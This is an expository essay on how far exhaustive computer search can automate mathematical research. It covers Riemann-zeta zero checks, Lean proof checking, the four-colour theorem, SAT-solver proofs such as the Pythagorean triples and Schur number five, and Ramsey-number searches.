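# How far exhaustive search can go in automating research

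## What exhaustive search is and how insight can be measured

Exhaustive search answers a question by trying every candidate in a finite set. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 settings, so a thief can open it in at most 1,000 tries without learning anything about locks. Computers have produced some research results in a similar way, by checking all the cases, or a very large number of them, without anyone needing to understand why the answer held. Mathematicians have long asked how much research can be done without understanding, and the question has become practical now that AI systems produce proofs in bulk.

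Exhaustive search is valuable because its failures are informative. If the thief has tried all 1,000 settings and the lock stays shut, the lock must be faulty. Guided search tries only the candidates that a rule or a trained model ranks as promising. It can therefore cope with far bigger sets, but if it finds nothing, the answer may have been among the candidates it skipped.

Most real programs fall somewhere between these two extremes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the older computer-assisted proofs as more or less brute force, done by fixed programs that computed faster than people but proposed no ideas. In the systems that appeared from about 2016, a learned model chooses which proof step or example to try next, which Liu counts as a form of intuition. But these systems still search a narrow space that people fixed beforehand, and a program still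 checks every candidate, so Liu sees brute force in them too and leaves open where clever search ends and intelligence begins.

A search can skip candidates and still be exhaustive if someone has proved that skipping them is safe. The standard example is symmetry breaking. Noughts and crosses has nine opening squares, but only three are different once rotations and reflections are counted as the same (a corner, an edge and the centre), so the results for those three apply to all nine. Skipping squares based on an unproven guess makes the search more guided and less exhaustive.

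When a language model guides the search, candidates are hard to count because one attempt may be a paragraph long and another a hundred pages. The usual unit is the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Models write one token at a time and companies charge by the token, so the total number of tokens measures the size of a search and, roughly, its price.

### How fast candidates multiply

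Most searches build their candidates in steps. If each step offers b choices (b is the branching factor) and a candidate takes d steps, there are b^d candidates. With 10 choices per step, 5 steps give 100,000 candidates, which a computer that tests a billion candidates a second can check in a ten-thousandth of a second. At 20 steps there are 10^20 candidates, and the same computer needs about 3,200 years. This rapid growth is called combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps little, because with 10 choices per step, a computer ten times as fast can search only one more step in the same time.

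The search space grows even faster for proofs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) picture mathematics as a network of every statement provable from some set of axioms, linked by the rules that lead from some statements to others. They argue that the number of statements within a given number of deductions from the axioms generally grows doubly exponentially with the number of deductions. Their illustration, which they admit is silly, uses a single rule: from any two statements A and B, conclude "A and B". Start with k statements. Pairing each with each gives about k^2 new ones, ignoring small factors such as "A and B" being the same as "B and A". Pairing those gives k^4, then k^8, and after j rounds k^(2^j), because the exponent doubles every round.

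| Steps | Candidates with 10 choices per step | Statements from pairing, starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10^2 |
| 2 | 100 | 10^4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10^8 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10^32 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^1,048,576 |

This growth is partly a result of counting by rounds. The statements double in length each round, and if we count by length instead, the growth is only exponential. That is still a problem for anyone who hopes to find theorems by listing them from the axioms upward, because the program would produce true statements forever and nearly all of them would be worthless.

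### The size of an insight

A set of 10^20 candidates is too large to try one by one, so where searches of that kind have succeeded, some idea made the set smaller. Any such idea counts here as an insight, and its size is the factor by which it cuts the number of candidates left to try. Suppose somebody proves that at each of the 20 steps, seven of the ten choices cannot lead to a solution. Then 3^20 candidates remain, about 3.5 billion, and the computer that needed 3,200 years finishes in under four seconds. The insight has a size of about 29 billion. The symmetry of the noughts-and-crosses board reduces the opening moves to try from nine to three, so it has a size of three.

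The measure is rough. It depends on the choice of original set, and a very large set, such as all possible strings of symbols, makes the insight in any idea look enormous. It also breaks down when an idea reduces infinitely many cases to a finite list, because the factor is then infinite and only the length of the list can be compared.

### Witnesses and impossibility proofs

How much searching a question takes depends on which answer is true. Sometimes a single object, called a witness, settles the question, and anyone can check it quickly once somebody has found it.

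A recent example is a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by four, and from 2005 the smallest size without a known example was 668. Liu reports that in August 2026 Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a matrix of that size, together with examples for the other eleven missing sizes below 2,000. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a 668-by-668 table with plus and minus ones, a number with more than 134,000 digits. Checking one finished table means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which an ordinary computer can do in a moment.

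If no such table existed, no single example could have proved it. A proof would have had to rule out all 2^446,224 candidates. Search alone would have had to cover every one, so someone would have needed an argument that rules out huge blocks of tables at once. Failing to find a table would not have been enough, since a matrix of size 668 existed throughout the two decades in which nobody found one.

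A SAT solver is a program that can return either kind of answer. It takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and decides whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Many finite problems translate into this form (the table above would need a variable for each of its places). If a suitable assignment exists, the solver prints it as a witness. If none exists, the solver can print a proof of this that a separate, simpler program can check.

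A formula with n true-or-false variables has 2^n assignments, but a solver rarely tries them one at a time. For example, the conditions "a or b", "if a then b" and "not b" can't all hold. Since b has to be false, a has to be true for "a or b" to hold, but then "if a then b" fails. This reasoning rules out all four assignments as conclusively as trying each one. On harder formulas a solver can run out of such shortcuts, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that no method is fast on every formula.

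### Trillions of zeros and no proof

The twelve new Hadamard matrices settle the conjecture for twelve sizes, but it covers infinitely many, and no computer can check them all. The best-documented example of this gap between checking cases and proving a conjecture is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros (the inputs at which its value is zero) carry information about the distribution of the primes. The trivial zeros are at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that all the others, of which there are infinitely many, lie on the vertical line of numbers with real part 1/2. A single nontrivial zero off that line would disprove it.

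People have searched for a zero off the critical line for more than a century without finding one. The survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the records: 15 zeros checked by Gram in 1903, 1,104 by Turing in 1950 on an early Manchester computer, 1.5 billion in 1986, and 10^13 in 2004. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12*, then checked 12,363,153,437,138 zeros with full rigour, using about 7.5 million core hours, or some 850 years on a single processor core.

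Their program evaluates a rescaled version of the zeta function at closely spaced points along the line and counts the sign changes. This function takes only real values on the line, so it must pass through zero wherever it changes sign. A method that goes back to Turing then confirms that the count matches the total number of zeros up to the given height, on or off the line, so all of them must be on it.

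Platt and Trudgian used arithmetic that carries a guaranteed error bound with every number, which made their calculation rigorous but slower. Gourdon's 2004 calculation covered the line 725 times as fast per unit of computing, partly because it used ordinary computer arithmetic, but other mathematicians could not tell whether rounding errors had built up in it. Platt and Trudgian were still about 29 times as fast as Wedeniwski's older calculation, and they credit this to algorithms based on the fast Fourier transform. That idea had a large effect, but it removed no zero from the list, so the measure of insight does not count it.

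A check like this is a proof for the range it covers but only evidence about anything above it, and in number theory such evidence can mislead. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x and li(x) a standard estimate of that number. Platt and Trudgian recall that the estimate is too high for every x from 2 up to 10^19, yet Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. Evidence about the zeta function may mislead in a similar way. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) points out that a quantity called S(t), which tracks how far the count of zeros strays from its smooth trend, grows very slowly. A height of three trillion may therefore be too low to show how the function behaves in the long run.

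A finite check can help prove a theorem about infinitely many cases when an argument covers all but finitely many of them. The ternary Goldbach conjecture says that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. A general argument covers the large numbers. For the rest, Helfgott's *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013) shows that a rigorous check of zeta zeros up to a height of about 3 × 10^10 is enough to settle every odd number up to 10^27. For the four-colour theorem, people likewise reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, and a computer checked the list.

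Nobody found such a reduction for the Riemann hypothesis, and the progress came from arguments about all the zeros together. In August 2026, *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) proved that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line, whereas twelve trillion zeros are 0% of an infinite total. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the proof uses an inequality about sums over powers of primes, so it does not work by inspecting zeros.

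### Proof checkers and what they leave open

Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language with a proof checker attached. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software does the checking because there are too many steps for people. In Lean, every proof has to pass through a small trusted component called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in the kernel. Users can guard against kernel bugs by running the same proof through several independently written checkers. One of these checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes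 this proof as ruling out programming mistakes in the checker itself, though not in the compiler underneath it.

Checking a proof can take much less work than finding it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nanoda, an independent checker, checked all of Alpöge's proof in under 28 minutes. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

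A checker cannot establish that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. The Riemann hypothesis did not have this problem, because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.

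Lean also allows an unusually direct comparison between argument and enumeration. A week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted the announcement of a project that had verified the hypothesis in Lean up to height 10^8, a range containing roughly 250 million zeros. The project needed 240,000 hours of processor time and 240 million lines, nearly one per zero. Alpöge's 17 million lines cover every zero. Rubinstein notes that within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues had rewritten them in about 76,000 lines.

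Measured by the factor alone, then, this proof is as large an insight as there could be, but the factor does not measure explanation. As Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks establish that the code proves the statement without explaining the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Very few people, if any, could then have explained why the theorem is true.

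The factor also takes the question as given, though much of the skill in research lies in choosing the question. Barkeshli and colleagues include that choice in their criteria for autonomous mathematical discovery. They say an agent should propose its own theorems and definitions, pick out a small number as interesting, explain why it chose them, and have enough taste to put together a research programme. It is hard to see what set of candidates one would count to measure this skill.

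## Proofs that check every case, from four colours to Schur number five

The four-colour theorem was the first famous theorem whose proof depended on a computer checking more cases than people could by hand. It says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to Francis Guthrie, who was colouring the counties of England in 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois answered it in 1976. There are infinitely many possible maps, so people had to reduce the question to a finite number of cases before a computer could help.

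### From infinitely many maps to a list

If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. Four colours would then be enough for every map with fewer countries than that one. The proof shows that this smallest map cannot exist.

The argument uses configurations, which are small clusters of neighbouring countries. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to the cluster, sometimes after swapping some colours outside it. The smallest map that needs more than four colours, if one existed, could not contain a reducible configuration, because the rest of the map would be small enough to four-colour and that colouring would extend to the cluster. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every map must contain at least one of them, so finding an unavoidable list of reducible configurations is enough to prove the theorem.

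Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879 with a very short list. He only needed to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. Every such map has a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, so these four cases form an unavoidable list. Two or three neighbours always leave a colour free. When a country had four neighbours of four different colours, Kempe picked two of the colours, say red and green, and swapped them throughout a connected block of red and green countries. This keeps the map correctly coloured, and the right swap frees a colour for the country in the middle. For five neighbours he made two swaps at once, but Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that they can interfere with each other. Later mathematicians had to replace the country with five neighbours in Kempe's list with larger configurations.

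To prove that a list is unavoidable, Appel and Haken used Heinrich Heesch's method of discharging. Each country with k neighbours starts with a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon gets 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on any map of this kind add up to 12. Fixed rules then move charge between countries without changing the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. The skill is in finding rules that allow this only near a configuration on the list.

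Wilson gives a small example, which proves that if every country has at least five neighbours, some pentagon must touch another pentagon or a hexagon. Suppose none does. Let each pentagon pass a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours, which leaves pentagons and hexagons with a charge of 0. A heptagon starts at −1, so it needs at least six pentagons among its seven neighbours to become positive, but then two of those pentagons would touch. Countries with eight or more neighbours start too low to become positive. No country therefore has a positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12.

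### What the computer checked

The computer tested whether configurations were reducible. In 1913 George Birkhoff had done this by hand for a cluster of four pentagons surrounded by a ring of six countries. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the pentagons directly, and the other fifteen do so after swaps like Kempe's. The number of colourings roughly triples with each extra country in the ring, so a ring of 14 has 199,291 and a ring of 18 has more than 16 million. Computing time grew by a factor of about four per country.

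In 1970 one of Heesch's discharging experiments left about 8,900 configurations to check, some with rings of 18 vertices. Appel and Haken later estimated that checking a thousand configurations of that size would take more than 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, on a fast computer.

Haken's main idea was to design the list around what the computer could test. Heesch had noticed three visible features that seemed to stop a configuration from being reducible, so Haken and Appel looked for an unavoidable list without any of them. If the computer had not shown a configuration to be reducible after 90 minutes on one of their IBM machines, or 30 minutes on a faster one, they replaced it with others. They also kept improving the discharging rules until no configuration needed a ring larger than 14.

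The final version had 487 rules. Appel and Haken checked about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand to show that their list of configurations was unavoidable, while computers tested some 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours. After removing repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones, they published a list of 1,482.

They had found this list by guided search, since overlooking other lists didn't matter. Only the test of each configuration had to be exhaustive. Because other lists would also work, they could replace any configuration that turned out to be faulty, which made the proof robust. Wilson describes them as having, in effect, many thousands of proofs.

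The part done by hand worried some mathematicians more than the computing did. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) write that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They soon gave up trying to read it and spent a year making their own proof with the same approach. Their proof has 633 configurations and 32 rules, and a computer can check in a few minutes that the set of configurations is unavoidable.

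A shorter list isn't always faster to check. Appel remarked that it makes no sense to replace twelve configurations that take five minutes with one that takes two hours. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, returned to a longer list of 2,822 configurations to use only the simplest kind of reducibility, which needs no changes to the map beyond recolouring. The length of the list depends on which tests the prover allows, so it is a poor measure of the insight in the proof.

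Both the 1976 and the 1997 proofs relied on ordinary computer programs. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that rerunning a program on the same input does not reveal programmer mistakes, the most common cause of error. In 2005 he finished a formal version of the 1997 proof in Coq, a proof checker comparable to Lean. The largest configurations involve about 20 million cases each. Gonthier avoided writing these out as logical steps by proving once that his testing program was correct and then running it inside Coq. This part took a few months of part-time work. Formalizing the basic theory of maps, where earlier proofs could appeal to pictures, took a few years.

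### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

People designed the list of cases for the four-colour theorem. In more recent proofs, a SAT solver designs the list as well.

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that no such colouring exists. It is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

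To state the problem for a SAT solver, let the variable x₃ be true if 3 is red and false if it is blue, and likewise for the other numbers. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions, which logicians call clauses:

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅)

The first clause rules out three blues, and the second rules out three reds. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. A 19-line program writes them out.

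There are 2^7,825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. A smaller puzzle from *The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) shows why nobody has to try them all. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue so that whenever a + b = c, with a and b different, the three numbers are not all the same colour. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 and 4 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Since 2 + 4 = 6, 6 must be blue, which forces 7 and 9 to be red because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red. This rules out all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue. Six such cases cover all 512 colourings and prove that none works.

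For the Pythagorean problem, Heule and colleagues began by simplifying the formula. They dropped the numbers that belong to no triple, since these can take either colour, which left 6,494. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple can be deleted too, because the number can be coloured last, with whichever colour keeps the three from all matching. Each deletion may leave other numbers in only one triple, so the program repeats the step until no such numbers remain. This leaves 3,745 numbers.

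They then broke the only symmetry. Swapping red and blue turns any solution into another, so they could assume that one number is red, and they chose 2,520 because it occurs most often. Together, the two steps cut the number of colourings by a factor of 2^4,081, a number with 1,229 digits, but the remaining 2^3,744 were still far too many to try.

The program then split the problem into a million subproblems, each with some numbers already coloured. It chose where to split by looking ahead. It provisionally made a number red and worked out the forced consequences, then did the same with blue. It preferred numbers for which both colours greatly simplified the formula. Some subproblems needed only 12 such choices and others 49. Splitting every branch to the same depth would have worked poorly, because some branches are much harder than others.

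The program split each subproblem again in the same way and passed the pieces to a second solver. This solver guesses a colour, follows the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, works out which choices caused it. It then adds a clause that forbids that combination, so one contradiction can rule out many untried colourings. Looking ahead works well for dividing a hard problem into easier ones, which the second solver can finish efficiently by learning from contradictions. Heule and colleagues call the combination cube-and-conquer, where a cube is a set of choices that defines a subproblem.

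The learned clauses also serve as the proof. A separate program checks each clause by assuming it is false and following the forced consequences. If these lead to a contradiction, the clause is sound. A slightly looser rule covers symmetry breaking, which removes some solutions but never all of them. The final clause is empty, and nothing can satisfy an empty clause, so the original formula has no solution. The checker also has to confirm that the million subproblems together cover every possibility.

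Finding the proof took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processor cores, and checking it took about 16,000 processor hours. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the problem into cases, and anyone can regenerate the rest of the proof from it in about 13,000 processor hours.

Their largest measured speedup came from adjusting the look-ahead rule. They estimated that the search would take a total of 300,000 hours with the rule's default settings. Tuning three constants by hand for this formula cut the time by a factor of more than eight. Hardly any of the human ideas were about Pythagorean triples rather than how to search.

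### Schur number five and Keller's conjecture

The same method settled a question that goes back to Issai Schur in 1917. Schur number k is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with k colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. With two colours the answer is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 is blue, 4 is red and 3 is blue, and 5 can be neither colour because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5. Mathematicians had known the value for four colours, 44, since the 1960s. Heule (2017) proved in *Schur Number Five* that the value for five colours is 160.

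Proving that no colouring exists can be much harder than finding one. A solver can find a colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute, but proving that no colouring reaches 161 took more than 14 processor years. Heule first removed the 120 ways of renaming the five colours, and his program then split the problem into 10,330,615 subproblems. His main idea was again about how to split. The usual look-ahead measures gave most weight to clauses that stop three numbers from sharing a colour, while Heule's new measure gave more weight to clauses that require each number to have some colour. His early experiments with an older measure had suggested that the proof would take many decades of processor time.

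The proof is more than two petabytes, about ten times the size of the Pythagorean one in the same format. Preparing and checking it took 36 processor years, well over twice as long as finding it.

Heule suggested a variant, in which a and b must be different, as a more realistic next target than Schur number six. Mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that its value for five colours was 196, but no exhaustive search supported this. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a draft by Fred Rowley, "Weak Schur number five exceeds two hundred", which comes with a single colouring that refutes the conjecture.

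Human mathematicians contributed much more to resolving Keller's conjecture. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1930 that if identical, aligned cubes fill a space of any dimension without gaps, two of them must share a complete face. In the plane, for instance, two squares must share a whole side. Oskar Perron proved this for up to six dimensions in 1940, and John Mackey found a counterexample in dimension eight in 2002, which also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues proved the conjecture in dimension seven, the only remaining case, in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019).

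There are infinitely many ways to fill seven-dimensional space with cubes, but between 1986 and 2017 several mathematicians reduced the question to one about strings of seven digits, each from 0 to 5. Call two strings compatible if they differ in at least two places and differ by exactly 3 in at least one. The conjecture is false in dimension seven if and only if there is a set of 128 strings in which every two are compatible. The strings fall into 128 groups of 2,187, and such a set would have to contain one from each group, so there are 2,187^128 candidates, or about 10^427.

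SAT solvers could not handle this formula as it stood. With general-purpose symmetry breaking, the computation took a few processor years. Brakensiek and colleagues fixed two of the strings and most of a third before the search began, by adapting Perron's arguments and using the fact that the conjecture holds in dimension six. Together with further symmetry breaking, this cut the time several hundredfold, to 43 processor hours.

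The opening argument was also the only part of the symmetry breaking that no computer checked. To test the formula itself, Brakensiek and colleagues generated the version for dimension eight, added Mackey's counterexample and confirmed that the solver accepted it. Some symmetry breaking can now be done without a person. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) describes a framework called SAT Modulo Symmetries, in which a companion program helps the solver avoid graphs that differ from others only in their labels.

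| Problem | Colourings or sets at the start | Subproblems | Processor hours to find the proof | Processor hours to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples up to 7,825 | about 10^2,355 | 1,000,000 | 35,000 | 16,000 |
| Schur number five | about 10^112 | 10,330,615 | 123,000 | 316,000 |
| Keller's conjecture, dimension seven | about 10^427 | 21,557 | 43 | 27 |

The number of candidates at the start is a very poor predictor of how much computing a proof will need. Schur number five had by far the fewest candidates but needed the most computing. The amount of computing depended on how quickly a few choices led to a contradiction, which the researchers could learn only by running the solver on samples.

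### The dispute over proofs that nobody can survey

Haken presented the four-colour proof to a packed hall in Toronto in August 1976. According to one report, the applause was merely polite. Many mathematicians disliked relying on a thousand hours of computing they could not follow.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko gave this unease its best-known form in 1979. He argued that mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, that is, to read it through and see for themselves that the conclusion follows. Nobody can do this for the four-colour theorem, so belief in it rests partly on something like an experiment, the successful run of a computer program. For Tymoczko, accepting such a result as a theorem meant changing the idea of proof.

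This has become weaker as an argument about reliability. People make mistakes in long proofs too. Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of detailed working by hand and found about 800 mistakes, though most were misprints and none was fatal. Checked certificates offer better protection than a second reader. Heule and Kullmann contrast the Pythagorean proof with an earlier result in the same field, the sixth van der Waerden number, which took months on several clusters and specially built hardware. That computation produced no proof, so nobody can verify the result without repeating the search. Heule's proof of Schur number five is far larger than the Pythagorean proof, but a formally verified program has checked it.

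A certificate makes the experiment that Tymoczko described much easier to repeat, because other people can write their own checkers. The proof still relies on an experiment, since someone has to trust that the checker ran correctly. They also have to trust the program that turned the question into a formula, but a person can check its dozen lines of code by reading them.

The complaint that these proofs explain nothing is harder to answer. Wilson quotes the mathematician Ian Stewart, who called the four-colour result "a kind of monstrous coincidence" because the proof gives no reason why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations should exist. Thomas, a co-author of the shorter proof, agreed in part, writing in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

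The Pythagorean proof explains a little of why the colouring fails at 7,825. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 of the numbers up to 7,824 have the same colour in every solution. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. But the only known reason those four numbers must have those colours is that the search found no alternative.

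Heule and Kullmann reply that some true statements may have no short proof, and that ignoring them would leave arbitrary gaps in mathematics. They distinguish the four-colour theorem, where people made and understood the division into cases, from "alien" truths, where only a solver could find a division small enough to check. They point out that engineers use the same solvers to show that chips and railway systems are safe, where a reliable answer matters more than understanding it. They also suggest studying huge proofs themselves, for instance by looking for recurring patterns that could shorten them.

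It is reasonable to think that some theorems proved by exhaustive search have no short proof, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. For the Erdős discrepancy problem, a conventional proof came a year after a computer search had settled one case. The problem asks whether, for any given bound, every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s contains evenly spaced terms, starting at the first multiple of the spacing, whose sum exceeds the bound in absolute value. In 2014 a SAT solver settled the question for a bound of 2 by showing that every sequence of 1,161 terms exceeds it. Terence Tao proved the statement for every bound in 2015, though the exact figure of 1,161 still depends on the solver.

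Heule and Kullmann knew of no such general argument for Pythagorean triples. With three colours instead of two, they could colour all the numbers up to ten million without making any triple all one colour, and they thought people might never find out whether the colouring can go on forever.

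## Ramsey and busy beaver numbers, where the next value is out of reach

An exhaustive search can stall because it has too many cases, and Ramsey numbers are the standard example. It can also stall because one of its cases is itself a hard mathematical problem, as happens with busy beaver numbers. In both sequences, computers have helped settle one value, but nobody has settled the next.

### From a party of six to R(4,5)

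The best-known Ramsey problem is to find the smallest party at which three guests must all know each other or three must all be strangers. The answer is six. In a party of six, any guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If the guest knows three, then either two of those three know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with the guest, or no two of them do and all three are strangers. The other case works the same way. Five guests are too few, because they could sit at a round table with each knowing only the people in the next seats.

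A graph can represent the guests at a party, with a point for each guest and a line joining any two who know each other. The Ramsey number R(s,t) is the smallest n such that every graph with n points contains either s points that are all joined to each other or t points with no lines between them. For example, R(3,3) = 6. A graph is (s,t)-good if it contains neither pattern.

In 1995 Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski proved that R(4,5) = 25. Mathematicians already had a (4,5)-good graph with 24 points, so the two had to show that none has 25. Twenty-five points form 300 pairs, and each pair is either joined or not, so there were 2^300 (about 10^90) graphs to exclude.

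Looking at the graph from a single point makes the problem much smaller. In a (4,5)-good graph with 25 points, no three neighbours of a point can all be joined to each other, because they would make four with that point. The neighbours therefore form a (3,5)-good graph, which has at most 13 points because R(3,5) = 14. By the same reasoning, the points not joined to it form a (4,4)-good graph, which has at most 17. The two groups have 24 points in total, so each point has between 7 and 13 neighbours. At least one point has an even number of neighbours, because adding up the neighbours of all 25 points counts each join twice, and 25 odd numbers can't have an even total. The search therefore only needs to consider points with 8, 10 or 12 neighbours.

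Complete lists of these smaller graphs exist. With 12 neighbours, for example, there are 12 possible graphs on one side and 1,449,166 on the other. Over the three cases there are about 58 million pairs. In a step called gluing, a program has to show for each pair that no choice from the at most 144 possible edges between the two sides gives a (4,5)-good graph.

Press reports at the time estimated the computing time at about eleven years on one desktop machine. McKay and Radziszowski wrote separate programs and compared the results to guard against programming errors. In 2024 Thibault Gauthier and Chad Brown replaced that safeguard with a formal proof in HOL4, another proof checker. They had a SAT solver prove that the gluing was impossible, rather than verifying the old programs. They reduced the number of proofs by merging similar graphs into patterns, so that one proof covered many graphs.

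### Why 43 points are too many

The next diagonal case, R(5,5), is still open. Geoffrey Exoo found a (5,5)-good graph with 42 points in 1989, so R(5,5) is at least 43. Angeltveit and McKay lowered the upper bound to 46 in *R(5,5) ≤ 46* (2024) by combining linear programming with many computer-checked cases. These were still the published bounds in October 2026.

Most specialists expect the answer to be 43. Angeltveit and McKay explain in *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (2017) that large computer searches have failed to find a good graph with 43 points. McKay and Radziszowski had collected 656 good graphs with 42 points, and in unpublished work from 2014, Lieby and McKay showed that any other good graph of that size shares no 37-point piece with any of the 656. Deleting any one point from a good 43-point graph would leave a good 42-point graph, and any two graphs made this way would share 41 points, so either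 all of them are among the 656 or none is. Nobody has managed to extend one of the 656, so a good 43-point graph would probably have to be very different from everything found so far. That is decent evidence that none exists, but the searches for 43-point graphs were guided, so their failure can't rule one out.

To prove that R(5,5) is 43, someone would have to exclude every graph with 43 points. There are 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 pairs of points and therefore 2^903 graphs, a number with 272 digits. Relabelling the points doesn't change whether a graph is good, and neither does swapping joined and unjoined pairs, so symmetry reduces the search by a factor of about 2 × 43!, or 1.2 × 10^53. That factor is enormous by the measure of insight used for the earlier cases, but it still leaves about 5.6 × 10^218 graphs. Even a millionfold fall in the price of computing would take only six digits off that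 number.

The Pythagorean triples problem started with far more candidates than this, but each of its conditions involved only three numbers, so giving two of them the same colour forced the third to take the other. In R(5,5), each condition says that some five points are not all joined to one another, or not all unjoined. Five points form ten pairs, so a solver has to settle nine of them the same way before the condition determines the tenth. There are 1,925,196 such conditions, but early in the search hardly any of them let the solver deduce anything.

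Gluing becomes difficult for a related reason. In a (5,5)-good graph, the neighbours of any point form a (4,5)-good graph, and so do the points not joined to it, once joined and unjoined pairs are swapped. Neither group can have more than 24 points. In a 48-point graph, the other 47 points must therefore split into groups of 24 and 23, so one group always gives a (4,5)-good graph of the largest possible size. There are only 352,366 of those. Angeltveit and McKay completed that list in 2017 and used it to show that no (5,5)-good graph has 48 points, by checking about two trillion cases.

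With 43 points, the larger group may have only 22 of them, and far more graphs are possible at that size. Angeltveit and McKay estimate that there are about 2.93 × 10^19 (4,5)-good graphs of all sizes. *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes this as far too many to enumerate. A proof by gluing would have to combine such graphs in pairs.

### Raising the lower bound and lowering the upper one

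Exoo's graph is a witness that a computer can check in a moment by confirming that none of its 850,668 groups of five points is fully joined or fully unjoined. *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)* (Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues, 2022) gives a more efficient check that uses the structure of the graph.

People looking for a witness can also guess its structure. Przybocki and colleagues wanted a (4,5)-good graph that stops being good if any single join is added or removed. They had ruled out graphs with 18 or fewer points, but with 19 points their SAT solver was still running after a day on one processor core. So they guessed that the points could be arranged in a circle so that whether two were joined depended only on their distance around it. Nineteen points have only nine distances, so the guess cut the search from 2^171 graphs to 512, and one of these worked.

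AI systems are already good at this kind of search. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) reports graphs for two larger cases, showing that R(6,8) is at least 135 and R(8,10) at least 345. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran the search programs while a person suggested strategies. Codex started on an ordinary workstation and found its first improvement, a graph with 343 points for R(8,10), in less than two hours. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Pro, found three more graphs of that size in separate sessions, each from a one-line request to improve the bound.

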